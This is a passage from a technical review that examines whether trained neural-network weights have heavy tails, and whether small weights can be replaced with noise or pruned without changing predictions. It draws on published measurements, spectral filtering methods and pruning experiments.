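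A bound below 1 still may not explain much about the original network. *Position* (2025) found that, in a leading family of compression bounds, the largest contribution came from the compressed network's errors on the training data, where the original networks often make almost none. On this view, such a bound mainly measures how much the compression damaged the network. The same could happen with replacement noise, because a network that has lost most of its small entries can have a short description and a valid bound while making many mistakes that the trained network did not.

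## Whether trained weights have heavy tails

The argument so far works only if the weights have very heavy tails. A few large weights account for most of the squared norm only if the tail index is close to 2 or lower, and the induction over layers lets us replace most of the weights only if the index is close to 1. Researchers have measured the weights of many trained networks, and the results vary by architecture, layer and measurement method.

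### Entries of image classifiers

Shin supports the assumption of heavy-tailed entries partly with *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, in which Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) trained two small networks on images of handwritten digits and compared the weights with several distributions. In both networks the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution described the tails reasonably well. The departure from a Gaussian is modest, since the largest 1 percent of Laplace entries by magnitude holds only 16 percent of the squared norm.

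Fortuin and colleagues also trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and fitted a Student t-distribution to each layer's weights. The distribution's degrees-of-freedom parameter, ν, is also its tail index, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. They found small values of ν in the early layers and much larger ones in the later layers, whose weights were approximately Gaussian.

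Shin cites the same paper for the opposite trend, that later layers become progressively more heavy-tailed, and presents resilient classification as a possible benefit of this. The experiments replace entries only in the last layer, and in ResNet-20 the tails tend to get lighter toward that layer.

Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early layers have heavy tails because each filter responds to a small region of the image. Its weights are large inside that region and close to zero outside it. In deeper layers the regions are larger, so this contrast is weaker. They also found that neighbouring weights within filters are correlated in every layer of ResNet-20, which conflicts with the assumption that the weights are independent.

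### What a fitted exponent can show

Shin also fitted power laws to the last layers of 12 trained classifiers and obtained exponents from 1.39 to 4.65. These are density exponents, so the tail indices are one lower, from 0.39 to 3.65. Seven of the 12 layers therefore have infinite variance. Treating the reported exponents as tail indices would give only one.

These fits are strong evidence for Shin's assumption only if the weights follow power laws, because the estimation formula returns an exponent for any data. The exponent also depends on the minimum weight size included in the fit. For a large sample of Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the formula gives a density exponent of about 1.4 with a minimum of 0.05σ, 3.6 with a minimum of σ and 7.2 with a minimum of 2σ. For Laplace weights, it gives about 3.1 with a minimum of σ. Every value in Shin's range could therefore come from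 Gaussian weights with a suitable minimum.

The package sets the minimum to the value that gives the closest fit, which limits this freedom. But Shin does not report the chosen minimum, the quality of the fit or a comparison with other distributions. We cannot tell from the exponents alone whether the last layers have power-law tails.

Methods that assume a stable law have a different weakness. They can give an estimate of α below 2, which under a stable law implies infinite variance, even when the weights have finite variance. The sum of K independent draws from a symmetric stable law is typically K^(1/α) times as large as a single draw, so one can estimate α by comparing the sizes of individual weights with the sizes of sums. Comparing the average logarithms of these sizes, with sums of 100 weights, gives an estimate of about 1.8 for Laplace weights, which have finite variance. The averages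 between 1.87 and 2 that Barsbey and colleagues reported for image classifiers are therefore compatible with finite variance.

### Entries of language models

Language models have far more weights, so their tails are easier to examine. In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted Student t-distributions to the weights of 30 networks to design a better four-bit number format. For most of the networks, the t-distribution fitted better than a Gaussian. The average ν across layers was 13.5 for FLAN-T5, 6.8 for LLaMA2-7B and 1.7 for Mistral-7B. The image classifiers ResNet18 and ResNet50 had values just below 3.

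Dotzel and colleagues chose ν = 5 for their number format because it was the most common value. At ν = 5, the top 1 percent of entries holds about 18 percent of the squared norm, close to the Laplace figure. Only Mistral-7B's average ν is low enough to imply infinite variance. These fits use the whole distribution, and the many moderate weights can affect ν more than the few in the tail, so ν describes the general shape better than the largest weights.

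In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) concluded instead that large models have Gaussian weights. They measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Across nine models for language, vision or both, the average kurtosis ranged from 2.83 to 3.33.

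Before computing the kurtosis, however, they discarded all weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes the tail. This would lower the kurtosis of a Laplace sample from 6 to about 3.9 and that of a Gaussian sample from 3 to 2.83, so the right Gaussian value for comparison is 2.83. Only one of the nine models, LLaVA-NeXT, matches it, and the others lie between 3.02 and 3.33.

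A Gaussian has 0.27 percent of its values beyond three standard deviations, and a Laplace distribution has 1.4 percent. Si and colleagues discarded between 0.49 and 0.82 percent of the weights in the eight models other than LLaVA-NeXT. These shares also suggest tails somewhat heavier than Gaussian and lighter than Laplace, with a few outliers that the filter hides.

In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) separated typical weights from extreme ones by dropping the smallest and largest tenth of the absolute weights in each matrix of 12 language models and fitting a Weibull distribution to the rest. A Weibull variable exceeds x with probability e^(−(x/λ)^k), where λ is the scale and k is the shape. The fitted k is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights and 1 for Laplace weights, and it falls as the absolute weights become more unequal.

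The value of k varied with the matrix's function. In feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, the median k was between 1.186 and 1.204 in all 12 models, almost exactly the Gaussian value. Attention layers combine information from different positions, using query and key matrices to determine which positions matter to each other. In two OLMo models, the median k of these matrices was between 0.76 and 0.99, and one matrix had a k of only 0.25. In five models whose attention units share key matrices, the medians were between 1.10 and 1.16.

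*Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025) reports a similar concentration in the attention layers of Llama 3-8B. Most layers had a kurtosis above the Gaussian value, with extreme values in the query, key and output matrices of the first block.

Ding's results for the feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B are hard to reconcile with those of Dotzel and colleagues. In a t-distribution with ν = 2, the 90th percentile of the absolute weights is 3.6 times the median, compared with 2.4 for a Gaussian. The ratio would be higher with ν = 1.7, and Ding's fit should detect such a difference. The averages cover different sets of layers, but Dotzel and colleagues also show a feed-forward matrix from this model that a Gaussian fits poorly. The cause of the disagreement is unclear.

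Weights can also change a lot during training and still have a near-Gaussian distribution. In five models with published starting weights, Ding found that the feed-forward matrices had moved far from their starting values, while the distribution of their weights kept almost the same shape.

### A few isolated outliers

Ding also found isolated outliers in all eight models that could be examined more closely. One measure is the ratio of a block's largest absolute weight to the 99th percentile of its absolute weights. In a Gaussian matrix with ten million entries, this ratio is about 2. The median across blocks ranged from 6.6 in Pythia-160m to 27.7 in OLMo-1-7B, and the highest ratio for any block was 107.

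These outliers appeared during training. In Pythia-70m, the largest weights matched the fitted distribution at step 1. By step 5,000 one weight had reached 9.8 times the 99th percentile, and the ratio was 14.3 at the final step, 143,000.

Such outliers produce a very large kurtosis but do not concentrate the norm as the argument requires. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian entries and one outlier at 107 times their 99th percentile. The outlier holds less than half a percent of the squared norm, so if we keep it and replace everything else, we lose nearly all of the matrix. A single weight can still have a large effect on the output, as a later section explains.

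Some matrices depart from a Gaussian in their smallest weights instead. In the early feed-forward layers of seven Qwen models, Ding found more very small weights than a Gaussian would have. In one block, many of them belonged to channels in which training had suppressed all the weights together. Setting these weights to zero should change little, but replacing them with noise as large as the matrix's typical weight could reactivate the suppressed channels. A matrix with many tiny weights may therefore tolerate pruning much better than replacement with noise.

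### The dispute over power-law spectra

The best-known claims about heavy tails in trained networks concern singular values. In a large matrix of independent entries with finite variance, the squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has a sharp upper edge. Martin and Mahoney found that in smaller or older networks, training pushed some squared singular values past that edge, leaving a gap between signal and noise. In modern networks they found a long tail, which they described with a power law, and no such gap.

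They also found that the fitted exponent, which can be computed without test data, was related to a model's quality. *SETOL* (2025), a later theory that continues this work, states that smaller exponents tend to go with better models, at least between 2 and 6, and treats 2 as a critical value. These are density exponents for the squared singular values, and at 2 the fitted distribution no longer has a finite mean.

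In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) disputed the power law using a Hill plot, which shows the exponent estimated at each point along the tail. The plot is flat for a true power law, because the exponent is the same everywhere, but slopes for other distributions, just as the exponent fitted to Gaussian weights rose from 1.4 to 7.2 when the minimum increased.

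They examined four image classifiers and found no flat region in three of them. In the fourth, VGG19, a middle range of singular values gave a tail index of about 1, but the index rose to about 2 for the largest values. Across a wider set of eight cases, statistical tests rejected a power law in six. For VGG19, the tests narrowly failed to reject a power law, but one with an exponential cutoff fitted better.

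Martin and Mahoney's theory also allows power laws with an exponential cutoff, which narrows the disagreement. Both groups find that training creates large singular values that random matrices lack. Thamm and colleagues also found that the directions belonging to most of the smaller singular values looked random, while those belonging to the largest did not, which suggests that the largest carry learned information. They reject the idea that a single exponent describes the tail. In their view, the fitted exponent is a heuristic summary of the spectrum, which can still predict quality.

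Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offer a statistical reason for such predictions. They derive a score for the last layer from a Bayesian model of training, under the assumption that the network fits its training data exactly. With the best choice of the model's one free parameter, the score is

constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW / their geometric mean)

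Lower scores are better. The score was strongly related to test accuracy in vision classifiers and in two families of language models. For spectra of a particular heavy-tailed form, the score has a minimum at an intermediate heaviness, so the analysis does not imply that heavier tails are always better. In vision models, the heaviness parameter separated underfitting from overfitting.

### Why heavy spectra do not imply heavy entries

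Wilson and colleagues take their heavy-tailed form from the 2025 model of Hodgkinson and colleagues, in which the spectrum has a heavy tail but the entries need not. To see how different the two can be, suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has random singular directions and squared singular values proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. These squared values follow a power law with density exponent 2, the critical value in *SETOL*.

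Each entry is then a sum of 1,000 terms, one for each singular value. If p_k is the share of the squared norm that belongs to the k-th singular value, the kurtosis of the entries is approximately

3 + 6 Σ p_k²

For this spectrum the sum is about 0.03, so the kurtosis is about 3.2, close to the Gaussian value of 3 and far from the Laplace value of 6. With a density exponent of 3, the kurtosis is 3.01. The largest singular value accounts for 13 percent of the squared norm in the first case, but that share is spread over a million entries.

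For such a matrix, keeping only the few largest singular values could preserve much of the output, but keeping only the few largest entries would preserve little. The evidence from Martin and Mahoney, SETOL, and Wilson and colleagues is therefore relevant to discarding small singular values, but it doesn't support replacing small entries with noise.

### Where the tails come from

One explanation for heavy tails is the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Shin cites a proof by Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu that this randomness can give the weights heavy tails even when the data are Gaussian.

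The mechanism is visible in a model with a single weight w, which predicts a target y as w times a feature a. With squared error and step size η, each update has the form

new w = (1 − ηs) w + ηr

where s is the average of a² over the batch and r is the average of a·y. Usually the factor 1 − ηs shrinks the weight. If a batch happens to contain large features, s exceeds 2/η and the factor enlarges it. Several such batches in a row can make the weight enormous. These runs are rare, and their probability falls with the size they produce in a way that gives a power law. The tail index α is the positive solution of

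average of |1 − ηs|^α = 1

For standard Gaussian features, larger steps and smaller batches give heavier tails, which have a lower tail index. With one example per batch, the tail index is 4 at a step size of 0.38 and 2 at 0.67. With ten examples per batch, the same indices require step sizes of 1.33 and 1.67.

This result describes how one weight varies over many training runs or over a long time. It would apply to the entries of one matrix only if those entries behaved like separate runs, even though they are trained on the same batches.

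*To Compress or Not?* (2025) argues more directly that trained weights follow stable laws. It cites evidence that gradient noise often has a power-law tail with an index below 2, and notes that sums of such noise converge to a stable law. The theorem behind this convergence assumes independent terms, but each training step depends on earlier ones. Many language models are also trained with Adam or a variant, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This limits each update from the gradient to a few times the step size, and sums of bounded independent terms tend toward a Gaussian. The measured values of ν, mostly well above 2, are also evidence against stable laws.

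Weight matrices can develop heavy-tailed spectra without gradient noise. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, trained two-layer networks on the full gradient rather than random batches, and heavy tails still appeared when the steps were large enough. In such cases the tail must come from structure that the updates build up in the matrix, and the directions in the tail can carry learned information.

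Experiments by Thamm and colleagues fit this account. They changed how far the weights moved during training by rescaling the network's output. More large singular values appeared when the weights moved far, while the spectrum stayed almost the same as that of a random matrix when they barely moved. The network whose weights barely moved still classified 50.4 percent of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 55.2 percent under ordinary training, so it had learned a good deal without a heavy-tailed spectrum.

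The causes are less clear for entries. In the five Pythia models, Ding compared the median k of the attention matrices with the product of the number of steps, the peak step size and the strength of weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights. As this product rose, the median k fell from 1.18 to 1.05, with some exceptions. The models also differed in size, and one had a different weight initialization, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

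### Rotating the coordinates

Large entries can also disappear without any change in what the network computes. If R is a rotation matrix, RᵀR is the identity, so

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

We can therefore rotate the features by R and replace W with WRᵀ without changing the logits for any input. The singular values and the Frobenius norm also stay the same, but the individual entries change.

In the three-class example, let R be the 4 × 4 matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all divided by 2. The features (2, 1, 1, 1) become (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the weights become:

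| Class | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| dog | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.65 | −0.75 | 1.4 |
| bird | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0.7 |

The original matrix had one dominant weight per class, and a threshold of 0.5 kept three of its twelve entries. After the rotation, the same threshold keeps eight, and the largest weight has fallen from 1.5 to 0.95. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rotation like this would spread a single weight of 10 across the whole row, contributing about 0.16 to each entry.

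Quantization methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant use this freedom. Rounding works badly when a few values are much larger than the rest, because the grid must stretch to cover them. QuaRot applies randomized rotations to spread out the large values, while SpinQuant learns rotations that reduce the rounding error. In transformers, neighbouring matrices can absorb the rotations, which avoids much of the extra computation.

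A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately limits where we can rotate the coordinates without changing the network's predictions, because rotating the function's inputs generally changes its outputs. The original coordinates therefore have a special role in those places. In the last layer, we can always insert the rotation after the features have been computed. The same classifier can then be written with either of two weight matrices, one with a few dominant entries and one without. Replacing the entries below a given threshold can preserve the classifier's labels in one set of coordinates and change them in the other.

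## Experiments that replace or remove the small part of a network

Shin tested replacement directly on 12 image classifiers, in the coordinates that training had produced. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with one class for each digit. For each network, Shin computed the mean and standard deviation of the final layer's weights, then replaced the entries up to one standard deviation with Gaussian numbers that had that mean and standard deviation. All other layers kept their trained weights.

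Shin repeated this with ten draws of the noise per network. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and its standard deviation over the ten draws. The networks are ordered by fitted density exponent, with the heaviest fitted tail at the top.

| Network | Images | Exponent | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | SVHN | 1.39 | 96.99 | 96.99 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
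| ResNet-110 | SVHN | 2.33 | 97.48 | 97.16 ± 0.14 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-56 | SVHN | 2.63 | 97.19 | 96.58 ± 0.39 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 2.84 | 94.46 | 94.26 ± 0.09 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-272 | CIFAR-10 | 2.89 | 96.63 | 96.51 ± 0.06 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 2.98 | 96.26 | 95.63 ± 0.63 | 0.63 |
| X-DenseNet-40 | SVHN | 2.99 | 97.08 | 96.97 ± 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 3.02 | 95.32 | 94.74 ± 0.30 | 0.58 |
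| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.22 | 93.90 | 89.19 ± 3.03 | 4.71 |
| ResNet-20 | SVHN | 3.34 | 96.60 | 94.60 ± 0.71 | 2.00 |
| PyramidNet-110 | SVHN | 3.64 | 97.56 | 97.28 ± 0.11 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 4.65 | 96.24 | 95.78 ± 0.15 | 0.46 |

Ten of the twelve networks lost less than 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and DenseNet-40 on SVHN lost none. The clearest exception was ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, whose error rate rose from 6.1 to 10.8 percent. Its accuracy also varied widely between draws, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lost signal is the same in every draw, so this variation comes entirely from the noise.

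The losses grow only loosely from the top of the table to the bottom, which is weak support for the idea that heavier tails make a layer more resilient. ResNet-164 has the largest exponent, but five networks with smaller exponents lost more. The rank correlation between exponent and loss is 0.41, and a random ordering of twelve networks gives a correlation at least this far from zero almost one time in five. Without the two ResNet-20 networks, the correlation drops to 0.26.

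Depth explains the largest differences better than the exponent does. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 all have a final layer with 64 features and 10 classes, and their exponents are close, at 3.22, 3.02 and 2.98, but the losses were 4.71, 0.58 and 0.63 points. Deeper networks may compute features that separate the classes more widely, which would give larger margins, but Shin did not report the margins.

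### Would a light-tailed layer pass the same test?

The final layer of ResNet-20 has 640 of the network's roughly 270,000 weights, so replacing some of them changes less than 0.25% of the network. The resulting error also does not pass through any later layers. The test therefore provides evidence about a single matrix but not about the induction over many layers.

A threshold of one standard deviation is also mild, whatever the tails look like. If the weights are Gaussian and the threshold applies to their absolute values, the 32 percent of entries above it hold 80 percent of the squared norm. That share of the squared norm is 83 percent for Laplace weights, but only 58 percent for power-law weights with random signs and a tail index of 3. Shin's test would therefore keep a larger share of the squared norm in a Gaussian layer than in many heavy-tailed layers.

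The large entries also hold about 80 percent of a weak pattern that training has spread evenly over Gaussian weights. Such a pattern makes some entries slightly larger and others slightly smaller, which changes both the sizes of the large entries and which entries count as large. The fraction of the pattern that remains in the large entries is approximately their share of the squared norm. At a threshold of three standard deviations, that fraction would be 3 percent.

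Suppose a light-tailed final layer has 10 rows of 64 independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, and the features of a cat photograph are identical to the cat row. The large entries alone give cat a logit of about 51, while the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 7. Replacing the small entries with noise of standard deviation 1 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 7.5 to cat's margin over each other label. In a typical layer of this kind, the noise would change the label in fewer than one in a million draws. Real features match the rows less closely, but the example shows that a layer can keep its labels in this test without heavy-tailed weights.

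Shin's test has no light-tailed layer for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the tails from the effect of large margins. It also has no run with the small entries set to zero, which would have shown how much of each drop in accuracy came from removing those entries and how much came from the noise, which is stronger than the entries it replaces. Shin reports accuracy but not how many predicted labels changed.

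The threshold is ambiguous because Shin describes replacing entries "less than or equal to the computed standard deviation" without mentioning absolute values. Read literally, this includes every negative weight, however large its magnitude. For Gaussian weights, the literal rule would replace 84 percent of the entries instead of 68 percent, and discard 60 percent of the squared norm instead of 20 percent. If predictions survived the literal rule, the result would be more impressive but weaker evidence that the largest weights determine the label, because half of the largest weights would be gone.

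### Networks trained to have heavier tails

Barsbey and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the missing control. They trained many copies of the same networks on the same images and varied the training settings to change the tails. Some networks were fully connected, with four or six hidden layers of 2,048 units. Others were convolutional, with eight layers of small filters that slide over the image. The networks had between 9 and 27 million weights. Each trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until it classified every training image correctly.

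Barsbey and colleagues trained the networks with batches of 50 or 100 images and a wide range of step sizes. Larger steps relative to the batch size gave lower estimated tail indices, as the theory of random training steps predicts. They then set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, without further training, and measured what fraction of its test accuracy each network kept. At the same amount of pruning, the networks with lower indices kept clearly more. The result was similar when they removed small singular values, or whole 3 × 3 filters from the convolutional networks.

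Removing whole columns from the fully connected networks worked poorly, although the paper's theorem predicts that it should work in a wide enough network. The paper suggests that these layers may have been too narrow for the theorem to apply.

This is better evidence that heavier tails and tolerance go together than Shin's table is, because the architecture and the data stay fixed. It still does not show that heavier tails cause the tolerance. The step size affects all of training, and the networks with the highest tail indices also had the worst test accuracy. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy ranged from about 72 to 80 percent. The settings that gave heavier tails may also have given larger margins, which would help a network survive pruning regardless of its tails. Pruning also adds no noise, so the experiment does not show whether the same networks would have survived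 replacement.

### Resetting whole layers

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) replaced all the trained weights in a layer, including the large ones, in two ways. Re-initialization resets the weights to their random values from before training. Re-randomization draws new values from the same distribution. The other layers keep their trained weights, and there is no retraining. A layer is "ambient" if accuracy barely changes and "critical" if accuracy collapses.

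In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, replacing the trained weights of any one layer with new random numbers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to the random values it had before training reduced accuracy substantially for the first layer but only slightly for any other.

This difference arises because the other layers had adapted during training to one particular set of random numbers, even though those numbers carry no information about the images. A histogram would not reveal it, since the old and new numbers come from the same distribution. Replacing an entry with different noise may therefore be harmful even if the entry was pure noise to begin with.

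The distance a layer had moved during training did not explain which layers were critical. Zhang and colleagues measured it both as an average over the weights and as the largest change in any weight, and neither measure was obviously related to the loss of accuracy.

Residual networks such as ResNet behave differently because they have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. The signal can therefore pass through even if the block's own contribution is wrong. In many blocks, the weights could be reset to their starting values or replaced with new random numbers without ruining the network's predictions. The final layer's weights could be reset but not replaced. This rules out the trivial explanation of Shin's results that the last layer of a ResNet might not matter at all. Replacing every weight in that layer with new noise loses the labels, so the entries that Shin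 retained must have preserved them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the average error after re-initializing one residual block at a time, leaving out the first block of each stage (a group of blocks that work at the same image resolution). ImageNet, the harder of the two datasets, has photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Images | Error before | Error after resetting one block |
|---|---|---|---|
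| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77 ± 1.38% |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74 ± 0.39% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54 ± 5.36% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42 ± 1.55% |

The deeper network lost less on both datasets, and both networks lost more on the harder one. This fits the idea that a network can tolerate the removal of a block when it has spare capacity, meaning more blocks than the task needs.

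Blocks that could each be reset alone usually could not be reset together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers at once, the deeper networks performed badly. Resetting every other block worked much better, and by choosing carefully they could reset up to about half the layers. They also gave several blocks new random weights in a smaller residual network with four stages of four blocks each. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1 percent originally, 89.6 percent with one random block in one stage, and 88.2 percent with one in each of the four stages.

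These joint results matter for Shin's theorem because it replaces entries in every layer, and errors that don't change the label on their own can change it together.

Random weights can be useful if the rest of the network is trained with them in place. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-152 with most of its residual blocks frozen at their random starting values, and again with those blocks removed. On CIFAR-10 the errors were almost equal, at 9.17 percent with the blocks frozen and 9.23 percent with them removed. On ImageNet the error was 35.75 percent with the blocks frozen and 41.50 percent with them removed. Fixed noise that is present from the start gives the later layers additional features, unlike noise added after training.

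### Removing singular values that look like noise

A different way to separate signal from noise uses singular values instead of individual entries. It relies on the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise. If an N × M matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and its tails are not too heavy, nearly all its singular values lie between

σ|√N − √M| and σ(√N + √M)

To filter a trained matrix, one fits this law to the bulk of its singular values and so estimates σ and the upper edge. One then sets the singular values below the edge to zero and multiplies the factors back together, which keeps only the few directions above the edge.

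Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix consists of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03, so the upper edge of its singular values is about 1.9. Training then adds 0.003 or −0.003 to each entry, where the sign is the product of a sign assigned to the row and a sign assigned to the column. These changes are a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but together they form a pattern whose only nonzero singular value is 0.003 × 1,000 = 3, well above the edge. The filter keeps this pattern and removes nearly all the noise. Keeping only the entries with magnitude above 0.09, or three standard deviations, would preserve about 3 percent of the pattern.

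Spectral filtering can therefore preserve the kind of signal that replacing small entries destroys. However, in this matrix, a pattern with a singular value below about 0.95, or changes of less than 0.00095 per entry, does not stand out from the noise, and the filter removes it. A singular value inside the noise range is consistent with pure noise, but it may also contain part of a weak signal.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, tested the method on image classifiers. The components of each singular vector of a random matrix are close to Gaussian, so they looked for vectors whose components were not. In the first hidden layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, these vectors began to appear at a singular value of about 2.3. The upper edge of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur law was about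 2, so the two methods nearly agreed on where the noise ends. About 14 percent of the singular values were above 2.3.

They then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In one convolutional layer of a small classifier, they could remove about 90 percent of them before training accuracy dropped. They saw a similar pattern in test accuracy for AlexNet and VGG19, two larger networks trained on ImageNet, where the largest singular values carried the useful information.

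The result was different for a copy of the small classifier trained on completely random labels. Its training accuracy fell sharply once Staats and colleagues had removed more than 30 percent of the singular values in the same layer. The network had memorized the random labels partly in directions of intermediate size. They report that the corresponding singular vectors looked random, yet removing them damaged the memorization. A statistical test for randomness therefore cannot be used to determine whether a direction matters to the output.

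Filtering can also improve a network's predictions on new images when some training labels are wrong, because it can remove what the network memorized from those labels. With 40 percent of the labels shuffled, the fully connected network had a test accuracy of about 41 percent. Removing around 90 percent of the singular values raised its accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points.

Staats and colleagues also corrected the large singular values, which noise pushes upward. In the example above, the pattern's singular value of 3 would appear as about 3.3, and the correction would move it back down. Removal and correction together raised test accuracy by up to 6 points for networks trained with wrong labels. With 20 percent of the labels shuffled, the average gain was about 1 point. Staats and colleagues used 2,000 images outside the training set to choose how many singular values to remove.

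Filtering did not help every network. When they trained the fully connected networks for much longer than needed to fit the data, accuracy fell earlier as they removed singular values, and never improved. They suggest that the long training had mixed the signal and the noise, leaving no clear boundary between them. For VGG19, filtering the first two layers raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the images used to choose the settings, but did not raise it on the separate test images.

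### Splitting a matrix into noise and signal

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, turned the idea of a boundary into a theorem. They write a trained weight matrix as W = R + S, where R is random and S is the structure learned from the data. Their simplest version concerns a network with three weight matrices, W₁, W₂ and W₃, and splits the N × N middle one. It makes these assumptions:

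- The entries of R are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance at most 1/N.
- S has a fixed number of nonzero singular values, however large N becomes, and each is large enough to stand out from the noise.
- For every training input s, the quantity a = ‖W₃‖₁‖W₁s‖ / N^(3/8) tends to zero as N grows. Here ‖W₃‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of W₃.

Their lemma limits what happens to a logit when S replaces W₂:

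P(the logit changes by more than a) ≤ 2 exp(−N^(1/4)/2)

This happens because the independent terms largely cancel, as they do in the one-layer bound. For a fixed vector v, each component of Rv is a sum of N independent terms and has a standard deviation of at most ‖v‖/√N. R therefore contributes little to each component when the network is wide, and the last matrix cannot amplify that contribution by much if a is small.

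The probability in the lemma falls slowly with width, from at most 12 percent for N = 1,000 to at most 1.3 percent for N = 10,000. If a is smaller than half the margin and no logit changes by more than a, the predicted label also stays the same.

This argument does not depend on heavy tails. The discarded part is Gaussian, and the retained part may be spread thinly over all the entries. The independence assumption is also easier to satisfy than Shin's, because a weak pattern shared by many small weights can belong to S. But R must still be independent of the features it multiplies, and the Marchenko–Pastur fit cannot establish that.

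The paper also proves two theorems about training with weight decay, which adds a penalty of μ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The first is that removing the random part R from a wide network lowers the total loss by approximately μ‖R‖_F², because the penalty shrinks and not because predictions improve. The second is that if training converges to a local minimum of this loss, the random part must vanish as the network becomes infinitely wide. A substantial random part in a real network would then mean that training stopped before reaching a minimum or that the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

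Berlyand and colleagues also pruned vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention layers. They first applied the theory directly by removing small singular values, but this significantly degraded performance, so they left the step out. Their final method sets small individual weights to zero over 19 cycles. Early on, it removes more weights from layers whose singular values look random. It also trims small components of the singular vectors in alternate cycles, and after each cycle it shrinks the remaining weights without using training data.

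A transformer with 86.5 million weights had an ImageNet accuracy of 85.1 percent. Removing about 30 percent of the weights lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points, and one pass of further training over the data reduced the drop to 0.6 points. A larger model with about 300 million weights lost 0.8 points at the same level of pruning and recovered all of it after one pass. With half its weights removed, the larger model reached 84.48 percent after 12 passes, compared with 85.85 percent originally.

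Berlyand and colleagues found a similar effect of size in DeiT, another family of vision transformers. When they cut computation by 21 to 25 percent without further training, the smallest model lost 1.11 points, the middle one 0.89 and the largest 0.38.

These accuracies are good for pruning, but they do not test the lemma, because the method removes small entries and keeps the small singular values. They do not require heavy tails either, because removing the smallest 30 percent of Gaussian weights eliminates only 1.5 percent of the squared norm, and removing the smallest half eliminates 7 percent.

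Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues had earlier reported far larger reductions on easier tasks in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023). They removed small singular values every seven passes over the data during training. Fully connected networks pruned this way reached about 98.5 percent accuracy on MNIST and ended with 43 to 49 percent fewer parameters. Without pruning, the same networks reached an accuracy of only 70 to 85 percent.

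The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the unpruned networks performed unusually poorly. The fully connected networks that Barsbey and colleagues trained on MNIST reached around 98 percent accuracy without pruning. In the 2023 experiments, the networks set negative logits to zero. If a class has a negative logit for every training image, its weights receive no training signal, which may be why the unpruned networks stopped improving. Pruning during training seems to have helped them escape this state. Pruning also worked best when it kept some of the small singular values.

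The same paper gives the most extreme example of small weights that can be removed. A fully connected network with about 31 million weights reached roughly 89 percent accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Setting more than 99.5 percent of its parameters to zero after training lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point. The network was far larger than the task needed, so the result reflects its spare capacity as much as its heavy tails.

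### Noise in the weights of large language models

Recent tests on language models add noise to the weights without removing anything. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added an independent Gaussian number to every weight of three models with seven to eight billion weights each. They measured the models' general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests at increasing noise levels.

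The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. The basin was wider in larger models, but in a model with half a billion weights, performance declined gradually. The width also depended on the ability tested. In the Llama and Qwen models, for instance, programming failed at lower noise levels than refusals did.

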